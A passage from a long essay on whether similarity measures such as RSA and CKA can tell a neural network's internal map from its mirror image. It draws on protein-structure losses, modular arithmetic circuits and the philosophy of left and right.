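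A rotation then mixes units 1 and 3, with coefficients 3/5 and 4/5. The two units still respond in the same pattern, apart from sign, but the size of the response falls to 2/5 in unit 1 and rises to 14/5 in unit 3. In each of the first two divisions, one half now contains the weak unit 1 and the other contains the strong unit 3, each paired with unit 2 or 4. The correlation between the halves drops to 1/2 in both divisions, and the score becomes (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2)/3 = 1/6.

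The determinant does not affect this result. Reversing the sign of one unit after the rotation makes the combined transformation a reflection, but the score stays at 1/6. *Geometric Stability* also reports a larger simulation with 200 stimuli and 64 units, in which five underlying variables were spread across all the units. Expressing the activations along their principal directions changed the score from 0.903 to −0.008, although the CKA between the two versions was 1. The score measures how evenly the units share the geometry, so a rotation can change it even though a reflection may not.

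### Why protein models can learn the right handedness

Structural biology has a solution to the mirror-image problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a complete table of distances between its atoms determines that shape only up to a mirror image. The difference between the shape and its mirror image matters because most amino acids are chiral, meaning they have two mirror-image forms, L and D, and organisms build their proteins almost entirely from the L form.

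Some protein models are trained to reduce dRMSD, a loss that measures the difference between the predicted and true distances between atoms. *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025) points out that this loss cannot detect chirality, because changing every atom's position from x to −x leaves all distances the same. In three dimensions, this change has determinant (−1)³ = −1, so it produces the mirror image. The same sign change in a layer of 4,096 units would be a rotation, because 4,096 is even.

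In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 with a different loss, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). They gave each residue its own set of coordinate axes, called a frame, based on three atoms in the chain's backbone. *RumiFold* (2026) uses the same kind of loss for a language model that predicts protein structures. It explains that the calculation takes each residue in turn, finds where the atoms of all the other residues lie in that residue's frame, in both the prediction and the true structure, and averages the distances between each atom's two positions. *RumiFold* caps each distance at 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) to keep a few badly misplaced residues from dominating the average.

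FAPE can detect a mirror image because its frames may be rotated and shifted but never reflected. The three backbone atoms define a plane, and the frame's third axis is perpendicular to it, always pointing to the side that keeps the frame right-handed. If an atom lies 1 ångström above this plane in the true structure, it lies 1 ångström below it in the mirror image, an error of 2 ångströms, even though every distance between atoms is correct. Jumper and colleagues call this loss "the main source of chirality for AlphaFold". They also trained a version with dRMSD in its place, and their supplement has a separate section on the chirality of the network and its loss.

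A model can get handedness wrong even in a suitable space. *HighRes_Builder*, a study of nonstandard amino acids, found that AlphaFold 3 consistently predicted D residues as L, even when its input described the correct form. Its predictions had the right chirality in about 64% of cases. A model that always produced the L form would also be right whenever L was the correct answer, so this figure is no evidence that AlphaFold 3 can tell the two forms apart.

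The researchers could identify these errors because the predicted atoms have positions in physical space, which has three dimensions and a shared convention for right-handedness. An activation space usually has many more dimensions than the map inside it, and the order of its axes is arbitrary. To build a FAPE-like comparison for such a map, a researcher would have to choose the map's plane and which side of it is up.

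## When swapping left and right changes no distance

Swapping the left and right labels changed distances on the toy town map only because the town was lopsided. In a symmetric domain, the swap changes no distances, so a model that reverses left and right gets the same score as one that does not, even in a paired comparison.

### Why the scores are equal

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of a model and its target. Let P be the matrix that exchanges each item with its mirror partner and leaves any other item in place. Exchanging twice restores the original order, so P = Pᵀ = P⁻¹. The model's label-swapped twin has activation matrix PX. Suppose the swap leaves the target's dissimilarity matrix D_Y unchanged, so PD_YP = D_Y. The proof requires no further assumptions about X.

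For RSA, the twin's responses to two items are the model's responses to their partners, so the twin's dissimilarity matrix is PD_XP. This gives

ρ(PD_XP, D_Y) = ρ(PD_XP, PD_YP) = ρ(D_X, D_Y).

The last step holds because P reorders both tables in the same way, and a correlation does not depend on the order in which the pairs are listed. The twin gets the same score whichever distance is used for the model, even correlation distance, which an axis flip can change.

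For CKA, recall that the target's Gram matrix is L = −½HD²H, where H subtracts the mean. Reordering the items does not affect their mean, so the swap leaves L unchanged too, and PLP = L. The twin's Gram matrix is PKP, and

tr(PKP·L) = tr(K·PLP) = tr(KL).

The denominator stays the same as well, because tr((PKP)²) = tr(K²).

For Procrustes, Y and PY have the same Gram matrix, so PY = YF for some orthogonal matrix F. Then

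(PX)ᵀY = XᵀPY = XᵀYF.

Multiplying by F does not change the singular values of XᵀY, so the residual stays the same. Because PY = YF, exchanging the labels in a symmetric target has the same effect as transforming the axes, and all three measures are unchanged by that transformation.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a closely related result for a network trained to make the inner products of its responses match a given table of similarities between stimuli. If the similarities and the distribution of stimuli both respect a symmetry, the average error is the same for a code and its relabelled version. A random sample of stimuli can break this equality, although in their simulation the error remained nearly constant with a fairly small number of examples. The equality is exact when the list of stimuli contains both members of every mirror pair, as it does here.

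### The compass points

If north is at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), south at (0, −1) and west at (−1, 0), neighbouring points are √2 apart and opposite points are 2 apart. After east and west swap places, each is still √2 from north and south, and they are still 2 from each other. North and south have not moved, so all six distances are unchanged.

An inaccurate model might put east at (2, 0) and the other three points where they belong. Swapping left and right then changes the model's own dissimilarity matrix. For example, the north–east distance falls from √5 to √2, and the north–west distance rises from √2 to √5. The model's scores against the compass don't change, because the compass has the same distance for both pairs.

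Adding a fifth item, north-east, at (0.71, 0.71) breaks the tie, provided that north-west is not also on the list. North-east is 0.77 from east and 1.85 from west, so exchanging east and west now changes two distances in the target:

| Items | Model | RSA (Spearman) | Linear CKA | Procrustes, squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points | Lopsided, correct labels | 0.426 | 0.892 | 0.75 |
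| Four points | Lopsided, east and west exchanged | 0.426 | 0.892 | 0.75 |
| Five points | Exact copy, correct labels | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five points | Exact copy, east and west exchanged | 0.526 | 0.730 | 1.44 |

The five points still allow one swap that changes no distance, which exchanges north with east and south with west. This swap reflects the compass in the diagonal through north-east, so north-east stays in place. North-north-east would have been a better fifth item, because it lies on none of the axes of symmetry of the four cardinal points.

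A high score against a symmetric target can still be informative. There are 24 ways to label four points with the compass directions, and only eight of them, the symmetries of a square, reproduce the distances of the compass. A perfect score therefore rules out the other sixteen, such as swapping only north and east, which would put north opposite west. For twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, a perfect score leaves 24 of the 479,001,600 possible labellings, and half of those 24 run round the circle in the wrong direction.

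### Addition on a circle

In the compass example, a label swap gives wrong answers to anyone who asks the way. There are also tasks that a consistent swap leaves intact. Addition modulo p is an exact case. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, as with hours on a clock. Replacing every number by its negative gives

(−a) + (−b) = −(a + b),

so every correct sum turns into another correct sum. With p = 12, 5 + 9 = 2 becomes 7 + 3 = 10. The complete addition table is the same before and after the replacement.

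Small neural networks that learn addition modulo p tend to place the numbers on circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes two circuits that earlier researchers had found, called the clock and the pizza. Both represent a number a by the point (cos(2πa/p), sin(2πa/p)). The clock adds the angles of the two inputs, while the pizza averages their points. Replacing a with −a reverses the sign of the sine and leaves the cosine unchanged, so swapping the labels reflects the circle across the cosine axis.

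The arithmetic inside the clock works equally well in both directions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which trained an image generator to produce the sum of two pictured numbers, writes the calculation as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

with w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the frequency. When a and b change sign, both sines change sign and their product doesn't. In the matching formula, sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb), every term changes sign. The same circuit therefore adds correctly on a reversed circle, without any adjustment to the weights that combine the angles.

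Only the input and output labels distinguish the two directions. If someone swaps the input labels of a network that adds modulo 12, but not the output labels, then 5 + 9 becomes 7 + 3 and the network answers 10 instead of 2. If they swap both, all its answers are still correct.

Trained networks usually use several circles with different frequencies, and negation reverses all of them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained a network of 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 15, with each number written as its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and each pair of frequencies k and −k occurred about equally often. The phases, which give the position of each neuron's peak on its circle, were also spread evenly. An even spread looks the same when the circle is reversed, so it is what one would expect if the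 task has no preferred direction.

Multiplying every number by a suitable constant d is a relabelling that preserves addition, because d(a + b) = da + db. McCracken and colleagues use it to compare neurons that have different frequencies. Negation is the case d = −1. Most other values of d change the distances. With p = 12 and d = 5, for example, the neighbours 1 and 2 become 5 and 10, which are five steps apart. A network relabelled this way adds just as well, but it would get a lower RSA score against a plain circle of numbers.

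Multiplication removes the ambiguity. Since (−a)(−b) = ab, negating every number in a correct multiplication can make it wrong. For example, 5 × 2 = 10 modulo 12 would become 7 × 10 = 2, but the correct answer is still 10. A network that also had to multiply would have to distinguish 1 from −1.

### Months and chords

Examples from language are less exact. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. The paper proves that, given this pattern, the months' word embeddings (the lists of numbers that simple language models learn for each word) consist of pairs of cosine and sine waves running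 round the year.

These counts record that two months appeared close together, but not which came first, so two months forwards counts the same as two months backwards. Reversing the calendar, which swaps February with December, March with November, and so on, flips the sign of every sine but leaves the predicted Gram matrix unchanged.

Asking a model which month comes five months after November can expose the reversal. A model that had reversed the months but still treated "five" as five steps forwards would answer June instead of April. If it had also reversed the meaning of "five", the two errors would cancel and it would answer April.

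*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. One of them inverts the intervals of a chord and so exchanges major and minor chords, such as C major (C, E, G) and F minor (F, A flat, C). If the chord statistics have exactly this symmetry, comparing distances cannot reveal which chords are major. Similar label swaps might be possible for a colour wheel, by reversing the order of the hues, and for an Othello board, by exchanging left and right.

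### When the swap changes the model's own geometry

A model and its twin can score equally against a symmetric target and still differ from each other. The CKA between the lopsided compass model and its twin is 0.83, while the CKA between an exact copy of the compass and its twin is 1. How much a model differs from its twin depends on how the symmetry acts on the model's code.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give the exact condition. Write h(x) for the response to stimulus x, and h̃(x) for the response after a symmetry has relabelled the stimuli. The inner products between all pairs of responses stay the same if and only if one orthogonal matrix O satisfies

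h̃(x) = Oh(x) for every stimulus x.

One direction is the familiar cancellation, OᵀO = I. To prove the other, they choose a few stimuli x₁, …, xₚ whose responses can be combined to give every other response. These responses have the same inner products before and after the relabelling, so some orthogonal O maps each h(xᵢ) to h̃(xᵢ). Now take any other stimulus x, with h(x) = Σaᵢh(xᵢ). Then

h̃(x)ᵀOh(x) = Σaᵢh̃(x)ᵀh̃(xᵢ) = Σaᵢh(x)ᵀh(xᵢ) = ‖h(x)‖².

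Expanding the squared distance between h̃(x) and Oh(x) therefore gives ‖h(x)‖² − 2‖h(x)‖² + ‖h(x)‖² = 0, so the two are equal.

Their ring of four units, familiar from the comparison of the two kinds of mirror image, does not meet this condition. Each unit computes ReLU(cos(θ − θᵢ)), where θ is the direction of the stimulus and θᵢ is the unit's preferred direction. With the whole ring turned by an offset φ, the responses to neighbouring compass points have an inner product of

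sin φ cos φ,

which accounts for the earlier values of 0 and 0.5 at offsets of 0 and 45 degrees. The set of active units changes as the ring turns, so no single matrix can map the old responses to the new ones.

Swapping left and right can also change the Gram matrix, even though a linear readout can recover every direction perfectly from either version. When φ is 30 degrees, the inner product between the responses to a stimulus at 0 degrees and one 45 degrees away is cos 30° × cos 15° ≈ 0.84 on one side and cos 45° ≈ 0.71 on the other. A researcher who presented only the four compass points would miss this difference, because the inner product is sin 30° × cos 30° ≈ 0.43 for both neighbours at 90 degrees.

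If each unit still covers half the ring, the effect shrinks as the number of units, n, grows. When n is a multiple of four, the range of the neighbour entries relative to the diagonal is (2/n)tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four units, about 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. The effect can remain large if the units respond to narrower ranges of directions as their number grows.

Training does not necessarily remove it either. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on random two-dimensional data. Networks with four hidden units learned the evenly spaced ring. As training continued, the offset drifted and the Gram matrix changed with it. In networks with fifteen hidden units, noisy training lined the units up along four perpendicular directions, so the networks effectively had four units. When training was less noisy, a penalty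 on activity silenced all but four units.

They then trained 1,000 autoencoders on a single handwritten character from the Kuzushiji-MNIST dataset, shown at 180 orientations. The offset again differed from run to run. Among networks with fifteen active units, the CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91). The reconstruction error showed no clear relation to the offset (r = 0.03). Two networks could therefore reconstruct the images equally well but appear quite different under CKA, depending on their offsets.

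The last experiment used three pretrained image models: ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2. Shifting the labels of the rotated images lowered the CKA with the unshifted version. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present this only as proof that such models can show the effect. They do not claim that the shifted versions are functionally equivalent, and a model trained to recognize upright objects probably treats some orientations differently from others.

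Similarity scores can therefore differ when the function is the same, as CKA does for the shifted rings, and stay the same when the function changes. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirmed by measurement that rotating a layer's responses without adjusting the later weights changes the network's output, although the CKA stays the same. Swapping east and west on the compass also changes the answers but not the score.

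### Codes that merge left and right, and codes that keep them apart

For a given label swap, an activation matrix falls into one of three classes:

| Code | Condition | Gram matrix after the swap | Can a readout separate mirror partners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | PX = X | Unchanged | No |
| Orthogonally equivariant | PX = XO, with O orthogonal and PX ≠ X | Unchanged | Yes |
| Neither | No orthogonal O gives PX = XO | Changed | Yes, for at least one pair |

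In an invariant code, mirror partners evoke identical responses, so exchanging them changes nothing and there is no error to detect. In an equivariant code, the partners evoke different responses, and exchanging them can cause errors in the rest of the network. The exchange leaves the Gram matrix unchanged in both cases. The matrix still distinguishes the two codes, because the distance between partners is zero in an invariant code and greater than zero for at least one pair in an equivariant code. A model that put east and west at the same point would have a CKA of only 0.63 with the compass, so a perfect score shows that a model has not merged them, though it may still have swapped them.

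Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, show how a network can turn an equivariant code into an invariant one. They wanted to explain why neurons in AL, a face-selective area of the macaque brain, respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view. Similar behaviour appears in the later layers of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and record where each filter responds.

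In some networks, training makes the filter responses approximately reflection-equivariant, so mirroring the image approximately mirrors the map of responses. Mirroring a map only rearranges its units, which is an orthogonal transformation. A later layer pools the responses from different positions. Suppose a filter responds with 3 on the left of the image and 1 on the right. For the mirrored image, it responds with 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The sum is 4 both times, so the pooled code no longer distinguishes the two images.

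Farzmahdi and colleagues tested this on 225 computer-generated objects, each shown from nine angles between the left and right profiles. For each object, they computed the dissimilarity matrix D of the nine views and correlated it with a copy of D with the columns in reverse order. For faces, chairs and several other categories, the correlation was below 0.1 or negative in the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. It rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, which pools across positions. Replacing that layer with a plain average over positions gave a very similar result.

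This index reverses only the columns, whereas a label swap reverses both the rows and the columns, so the index measures how closely each view's distances to the others match those of its mirror partner. For four views with the one-dimensional code −2, −1, 1 and 2, reversing both rows and columns leaves the distances unchanged. Reversing only the columns gives a correlation of −0.81, because the code assigns different values to mirrored views. With the merged code 2, 1, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1 in both cases. A low index therefore does not mean that a label swap would change the distances.

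One reviewer objected that the index was hard to compare with earlier work, which had correlated dissimilarity matrices with an idealized symmetric one. Farzmahdi and colleagues argue that an idealized matrix also makes assumptions unrelated to mirror symmetry, such as how far apart different faces should be. In their reply to the reviewers, they attribute the negative values for faces to the strong difference between the front and back of a head, which makes every view except the frontal one asymmetric.

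Whether a network merges left and right also depends on its training task. Farzmahdi and colleagues trained two networks of almost identical design on the same photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored. The first was trained to give a digit and its mirror image the same label, and it developed the merged code even for faces, which were not in its training images. The second was trained to assign mirrored digits to ten separate categories, and its index stayed low.

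They also split each layer's response into two parts, corresponding to ½(X + PX) and ½(X − PX). Only the second part distinguishes left from right. In AL, the first part accounted for nearly all of the correlation between the models' dissimilarity matrices and the brain's. In an earlier face area, ML/MF, the second part contributed more. Even there, the correlation shows only that a model and the brain both separate left from right, and it would be the same if the model's left and right were swapped.

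Convolutional networks can also produce codes that are neither invariant nor equivariant under mirroring. A lopsided filter may respond strongly to an edge and weakly to its mirror image. Unless another filter does the opposite, mirroring the image changes the responses in a way that no rearrangement of units can reproduce.

### Checking a target that is only roughly symmetric

Few real targets are perfectly symmetric, so the practical question is whether a target is lopsided enough for a swap to show. A simple check is to compare the target with its own swapped version, using the same measure as for the model. If c is the resulting RSA correlation or CKA, then no model's score can change by more than

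√(2(1 − c))

when someone swaps its labels. Both measures are cosines of angles between two vectors. Swapping the model's labels has the same effect on the score as swapping the target's, and the target's vector, scaled to length 1, then moves by a distance of exactly √(2 − 2c). For Procrustes, Williams and colleagues' proof that the unsquared distance is a metric gives a similar limit. By the triangle inequality, the model's distance cannot change by more than the distance between the target and its swapped version.

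Suppose the compass target has east at (1.1, 0) instead of (1, 0). Its CKA with its swapped version is 0.9975, so swapping the labels of a perfect model would lower its score by only 0.0025. No model's score could change by more than about 0.07. If repeated measurements of the score vary by 0.01, the perfect model's swap would go unnoticed.

RSA with rank correlation can make the same target look far from symmetric. The Spearman correlation between the target and its swapped version is only 0.515, and it would still be 0.515 if east were at (1.001, 0). Rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so a tiny asymmetry can reverse the order of two almost equal distances. Measurement noise has the same effect, so a low rank correlation does not by itself show that the asymmetry is real.

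Researchers therefore have to compare the gap with the noise. If the target comes from repeated measurements, such as several people's judgements or recordings from many neurons, they can randomly split the measurements in half and compute a dissimilarity matrix from each half, D₁ and D₂. The correlation between D₁ and D₂ measures how consistent the data are, and the correlation between D₁ and PD₂P measures how closely the data match their mirror image. If the two correlations are about equal over many random splits, the data do not distinguish the target from its swapped version, and a model's score against them provides no evidence about a label swap.

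Farzmahdi and colleagues used this kind of split across neurons to estimate the highest correlation with the brain that a model could be expected to reach. They also randomly resampled the images 1,000 times to measure how much the scores varied. In a test of the label swap, each resample should include both members of a mirror pair or neither. The researcher should then calculate the difference between the model's score and its twin's within each resample, because much of the noise affects both scores equally.

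Even a clear difference between the two scores doesn't show whether a model has east and west the right way round. Suppose that, on the compass with north-east added, a model places the four main points correctly but puts north-east where north-west should be. Its RSA score is 0.526. Swapping its labels for east and west raises the score to 1, because every item is then in the mirror image of its correct position. Adding north-east lets RSA detect whether it is on the same side as east, but not whether that side is left or right.

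## Is there a fact about which way round an internal map is?

Suppose a researcher compares a model's responses to place names with a map T, gets a high score, and concludes that the model represents T with east and west the right way round. The invariances derived in the earlier sections suggest an argument against the part about east and west:

1. A score supports "the model represents T rather than its mirror image" only if it would have been different had the model represented the mirror image.
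2. The score would not have been different.
3. The score therefore gives that claim no support.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the first needs a small correction and the second is true of only some maps. A defender of the score can also object that there was no difference to detect.

### What a high score is evidence for

The important words in the first premise are "rather than". Suppose the researcher initially thinks it 50% likely that the model has no map, 49% likely that it represents T, and 1% likely that it represents the mirror image. The chance of a high score is 90% if there is a map, whichever way round it is, and 10% if there isn't. After seeing a high score, the researcher should change the three initial probabilities to 10%, 88.2% and 1.8%.

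The score has therefore raised the probability that the model represents T from 49% to about 88%, so it is not worthless. But the odds of T against its mirror image are still 49 to 1, as they were before the measurement. All the confidence about east and west came from the starting assumption, perhaps that models trained on English text usually get directions right. A researcher who had started with 25% for each orientation would have ended with 45% for each.

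A similarity score can be evidence about a map's orientation even though flipping the map leaves the score unchanged, because evidence only has to be more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If models that confuse east and west also tend to have less accurate distances, a high score makes that confusion less likely. But to rely on this, a researcher would first have to check the orientation of many models by some other method.

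### Did the score miss anything?

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "represented the mirror image" means. If it means an axis flip, the premise is true of all three measures, given Euclidean distances. If it means a label swap, the premise is true for a symmetric target, such as the four compass points. It is false for the lopsided town, because a perfect score in a paired comparison there rules out a model with the station and the hospital swapped.

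A defender of the score can now argue that the remaining case, the axis flip, doesn't matter. Each name moves with its point, so the map and its mirror image have the same distances between the same named places. On this view, the two maps are drawings of the same distance structure, so scoring them equally leaves out no structural difference.

The objection holds for distances but not for directions such as east and west. "The station is three kilometres from the hospital" is true of both a town and its mirror image, but "the station is west of the hospital" is true only of the town. A model could therefore answer every question about distance correctly and every question about east and west incorrectly. Claims about what a model represents often include directions of this kind.

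One possible fix is to include the direction words among the stimuli. Suppose the target map has a marker called "east" five kilometres east of the centre, with similar markers for the other directions. The hospital is then three kilometres from "east" and the station is six. Mirroring the town without the markers would change these distances, so a score could detect it, but mirroring both together would leave the distances unchanged. The distances therefore determine which places lie towards the marker called "east", but not whether "east" means the side where the sun rises. Philosophers have argued about questions of this form since the eighteenth century, beginning with the difference between left and right hands.

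### A hand alone in space

In 1768 Immanuel Kant used left and right hands to argue that space exists independently of the things in it. He called such pairs incongruent counterparts, meaning objects of exactly the same shape and size that cannot fill the same space. *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There* (Huggett, 2024) explains the difficulty with a list of all the distances between the parts of a hand. This list is a dissimilarity matrix for the hand. Someone who tried to build a hand from it could make a left one or a right one, and nothing on the list would show which was correct.

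Kant's opponents were relationists, who hold that all facts about space are about relations between bodies. NYU's *Kant and Handedness*, a set of lecture slides, describes two maps that reproduce the same relations between objects. A relationist has to call them the same map, but someone who believes in absolute space can call them different because their objects occupy different places in it.

Kant argued against the relationist by imagining that the first thing ever created was a single human hand. He thought it would have to be either a left or a right hand, because otherwise it would fit equally well on either side of a human body, which he considered impossible. Since the distances within the hand don't determine which it is, he concluded that its relation to absolute space must.

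Huggett defends a relationist reply, which he calls the fitting account. In a world containing many hands of the same shape and size, some pairs can be made to coincide by moving one hand, and others cannot. This sorts the hands into two classes, and which class people call "left" is a matter of linguistic convention. A lone hand has nothing to fit, so there is no fact about whether it is left or right. If someone then adds a body, the hand will match one of the body's two hands, depending on how the body is placed. The description of the lone hand doesn't determine which one it will match. It doesn't determine how far away the body will be either, and nobody concludes from this that the hand has a hidden property of "far apartness".

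Most philosophers have sided with the relationists on this argument. Severo (2011) describes a long line of critics, perhaps beginning with Peter Remnant, in *Three Remarks on the Interpretation of Kant on Incongruent Counterparts*, and notes that Kant soon gave up his main conclusion. *Kant's hands and Earman's pions* argues that absolute space gives no real advantage in explaining handedness. Among the dissenters, Rukgaber (2016) argues in *The Asymmetry of Space* that critics have misread Kant and that he had in mind a space made up of forces.

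On the fitting account, there is no fact about whether hands in two separate possible worlds have the same handedness, because they cannot be moved together. The activation spaces of two neural networks are separate in the same way. A point cannot be moved from one to the other until a researcher chooses a correspondence between their axes, and the researcher could equally well choose its mirror image. With only the activations to go on, there is therefore no fact about whether two internal maps are the same way round. There can be one once each map is connected to something outside it, as Kant's hand is when the body arrives.

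### Explaining "left" in words

Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics and science for general readers, asked in 1964 whether we could explain what "left" means to the inhabitants of another planet using words alone. The two sides can exchange any description, but they cannot look at any object in common. He called this the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, an early search for radio signals from other civilizations.

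Most attempts to explain left and right to someone on another planet are circular. Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* considers asking the recipients to purify some DNA and examine its twist. DNA usually forms a right-handed screw, like a spiral staircase that rises from left to right, but this description uses the words it was supposed to explain. Life on the other planet might also have evolved with molecules of the opposite handedness, so the recipients could not use their own bodies as a guide.

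The solution came from physics. In 1956 Chien-Shiung Wu studied the radioactive decay of cobalt-60, using a magnetic field to line up the spins of the nuclei. More electrons came out at one end of the spin axis than at the other. If the fingers of a left hand curl in the direction of the spin, the thumb points towards the end with more electrons. The recipients can therefore tell left from right by doing the experiment themselves. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* remarks that if Richard Feynman had given his lecture on the problem ten years earlier, he might have had to say that the known laws of physics offered no way to tell.

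A language model trained only on text is in a position much like that of Gardner's correspondents. Its training text connects "left" and "right" with other words, such as "clockwise", "heart" and "steering wheel". If someone swapped every pair of mirror-related words throughout that text, a reader who knew no English and had never seen the things described could not detect the swap from the text. The reader could in principle settle the matter by carrying out Wu's experiment, which English text describes, but not just by reading about it.

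### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem about structure in response to Bertrand Russell, who had claimed in 1927 that people can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that they would then know almost nothing about it.

Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system stand in a relation R exactly when their partners in the other stand in a relation S. For example, a map of a group of people might have a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The map then has the same structure as the group's network of acquaintances.

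Suppose someone knows only that some relation gives the world a structure W. Any collection with the right number of members has such a relation, because a relation can be any list of pairs. Excluding artificial lists does not help much. If four events are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is trivial but genuine, and it links the first event with each of the others. Newman concluded that knowing the structure is informative only if people already know which relation has it.

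Similarity measures avoid this form of the objection. If researchers could choose any function of the activations as their distance after seeing the data, they could match almost any network to any map. With RSA and CKA, researchers specify the distance or inner product in advance, so a good match is a real discovery.

Newman's objection also has a milder form, which applies to the mirror image. In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, Russell's position reduces all knowledge of the external world to how many things there are. On the second, milder reading, people know the structure up to isomorphism, which means they know how the objects are related but not which objects they are. Lutz considers this knowledge far from trivial.

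Newman's paper contains an example with the same symmetry as the compass. Four people form a ring in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and nobody knows the person opposite. If B and D swap places, the same pairs still know each other. Newman suggests that we could give each unperceived event the name of its counterpart on the structural map. But for the ring, as for the compass, eight ways of assigning the names fit the structure, and the structure gives no reason to prefer any of them.

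In a paired comparison, the researcher stipulates which row of the activation matrix belongs to "east". This leaves open what makes that row, or the network's use of it, about east rather than west. There are three main answers.

### Orientation as a convention

The simplest answer is that there is no such fact. On the fitting account, the two classes of hands are real but their names are arbitrary, and someone might say the same about the two ways of drawing an internal map.

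For some maps, there seems to be no fact about which way round they are. The signs of principal components are arbitrary, so a plot with east on the left is as faithful to the activations as one with east on the right. In a network that only adds numbers modulo 12, nothing about the task makes one direction around the circle of numbers the true one.

But a convention stops being optional once other people rely on it. Huggett gives the example of screws. People call a screw right-handed if turning it the way the fingers of a right hand curl drives it in the direction of the thumb. They could have adopted the opposite rule, but since they didn't, a manufacturer who labels left-handed screws as right-handed has made a mistake, and the screws will not fit. English speakers likewise settled the use of "east" long before anyone trained a network on their writing. A network that sends travellers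 the wrong way is therefore mistaken, even though the word's meaning is arbitrary. So the conventional view is plausible for activations considered on their own, but much less plausible for a map that affects what a network tells people.

### Orientation fixed by use

Many philosophers of cognitive science hold that an internal structure represents something because a system uses it, much as a traveller uses a map. *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2026) surveys these views, including those of Nicholas Shea and of Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. They all require a structural correspondence to help a system accomplish some task. Correspondence alone isn't enough because it is easy to find between things that represent nothing, as Artiga notes, citing Nelson Goodman and Robert Cummins.

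Artiga takes his definition of structural correspondence from Shea. Internal states v correspond to things in the world if there is a function f from the states onto the things such that

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) for every i and j,

where V is a relation between the states and H a relation between the things. If V and H both concern distance, the definition is as indifferent to reflection as RSA is. If f satisfies it, so does f followed by any exchange that leaves the distances in the world unchanged.

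A relation with a direction works better. In the toy layer for the town, let H be "lies east of" and V be "has a higher activation in the first unit". H corresponds to V, and exchanging the station and the hospital would break the correspondence. However, the same activations also contain the relation "has a lower activation in the first unit", which corresponds to "lies west of". Both relations are present whichever way the map faces, so we have to look at how the later layers use the activation to say that higher activation stands for east.

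In an example from Cummins, a driverless car has a card with a slit cut in it, and a pin that moves along the slit steers the wheels. Where the slit lies to the right of centre, the car turns right. If someone turned the card over, the car would follow the mirror image of its old route. If they also reversed the linkage between the pin and the wheels, it would follow the old route again. Whether a bend in the slit is a left turn or a right turn therefore depends on how the pin is linked to the wheels as well as on the card.

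Shea requires that later processing respond systematically to the relation between the internal states, that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's task, and that the correspondence help explain the system's success. His main example is place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. While the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that trace possible routes, and evidence suggests that the rat uses these sequences to choose a short path to food.

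The links between place cells have no handedness either, since they concern only which places are near each other. In a square arena, swapping the cells for the left side with those for the right would preserve every link. Each cell also fires when the rat is at its location, and Shea uses this correlation to explain which place the cell represents. So even in his theory, which is based on use, the map's orientation depends on a connection with the world.

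Artiga doubts that use of structure can explain as much as its defenders want. Crickets have simple on–off cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Such a cell meets a loose definition of structural representation, because the relation between its two firing rates corresponds to a relation between two sound frequencies, and this match helps the cricket escape. A stricter definition excludes the cell by requiring the system to use the relations between its states, as a traveller uses the distances between dots on a map to get from Paris to Berlin. But Artiga suspects that extra conditions like this one provide the real explanation, and that they may not pick out a single scientific kind. This doubt matters little for the question of orientation, because no condition stated purely in terms of correspondence between distances could settle it.

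The question is harder to answer when the network makes a mistake. Suppose it outputs "east" for a station that is in the west. Its map may be the wrong way round while the later layers read it correctly, or the map may be right while the later layers read it backwards. Both descriptions predict the same answers, because reversing the sign of an activation has the same effect as reversing the sign of the later weight. How the network uses the map therefore fixes only the combined orientation of the map and its readout. Attributing the error to one of them requires another standard, such as how other parts of the network read the same map. But if one later layer treats a high activation as "east" and another treats it as "west", there may be no single answer to which way round the map is. Researchers can investigate how the layers read the map by changing the activations and observing the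 effect on the answers.

### Orientation fixed by causes

According to causal theories of reference, a word refers to something because a chain of events connects the two. A name, for instance, refers to a person because someone gave that person the name and others passed it on. Several philosophers have proposed that words in language models refer in a similar way. On this view, "east" means east because people used it for the direction of sunrise, and the model learned the word from what they wrote.

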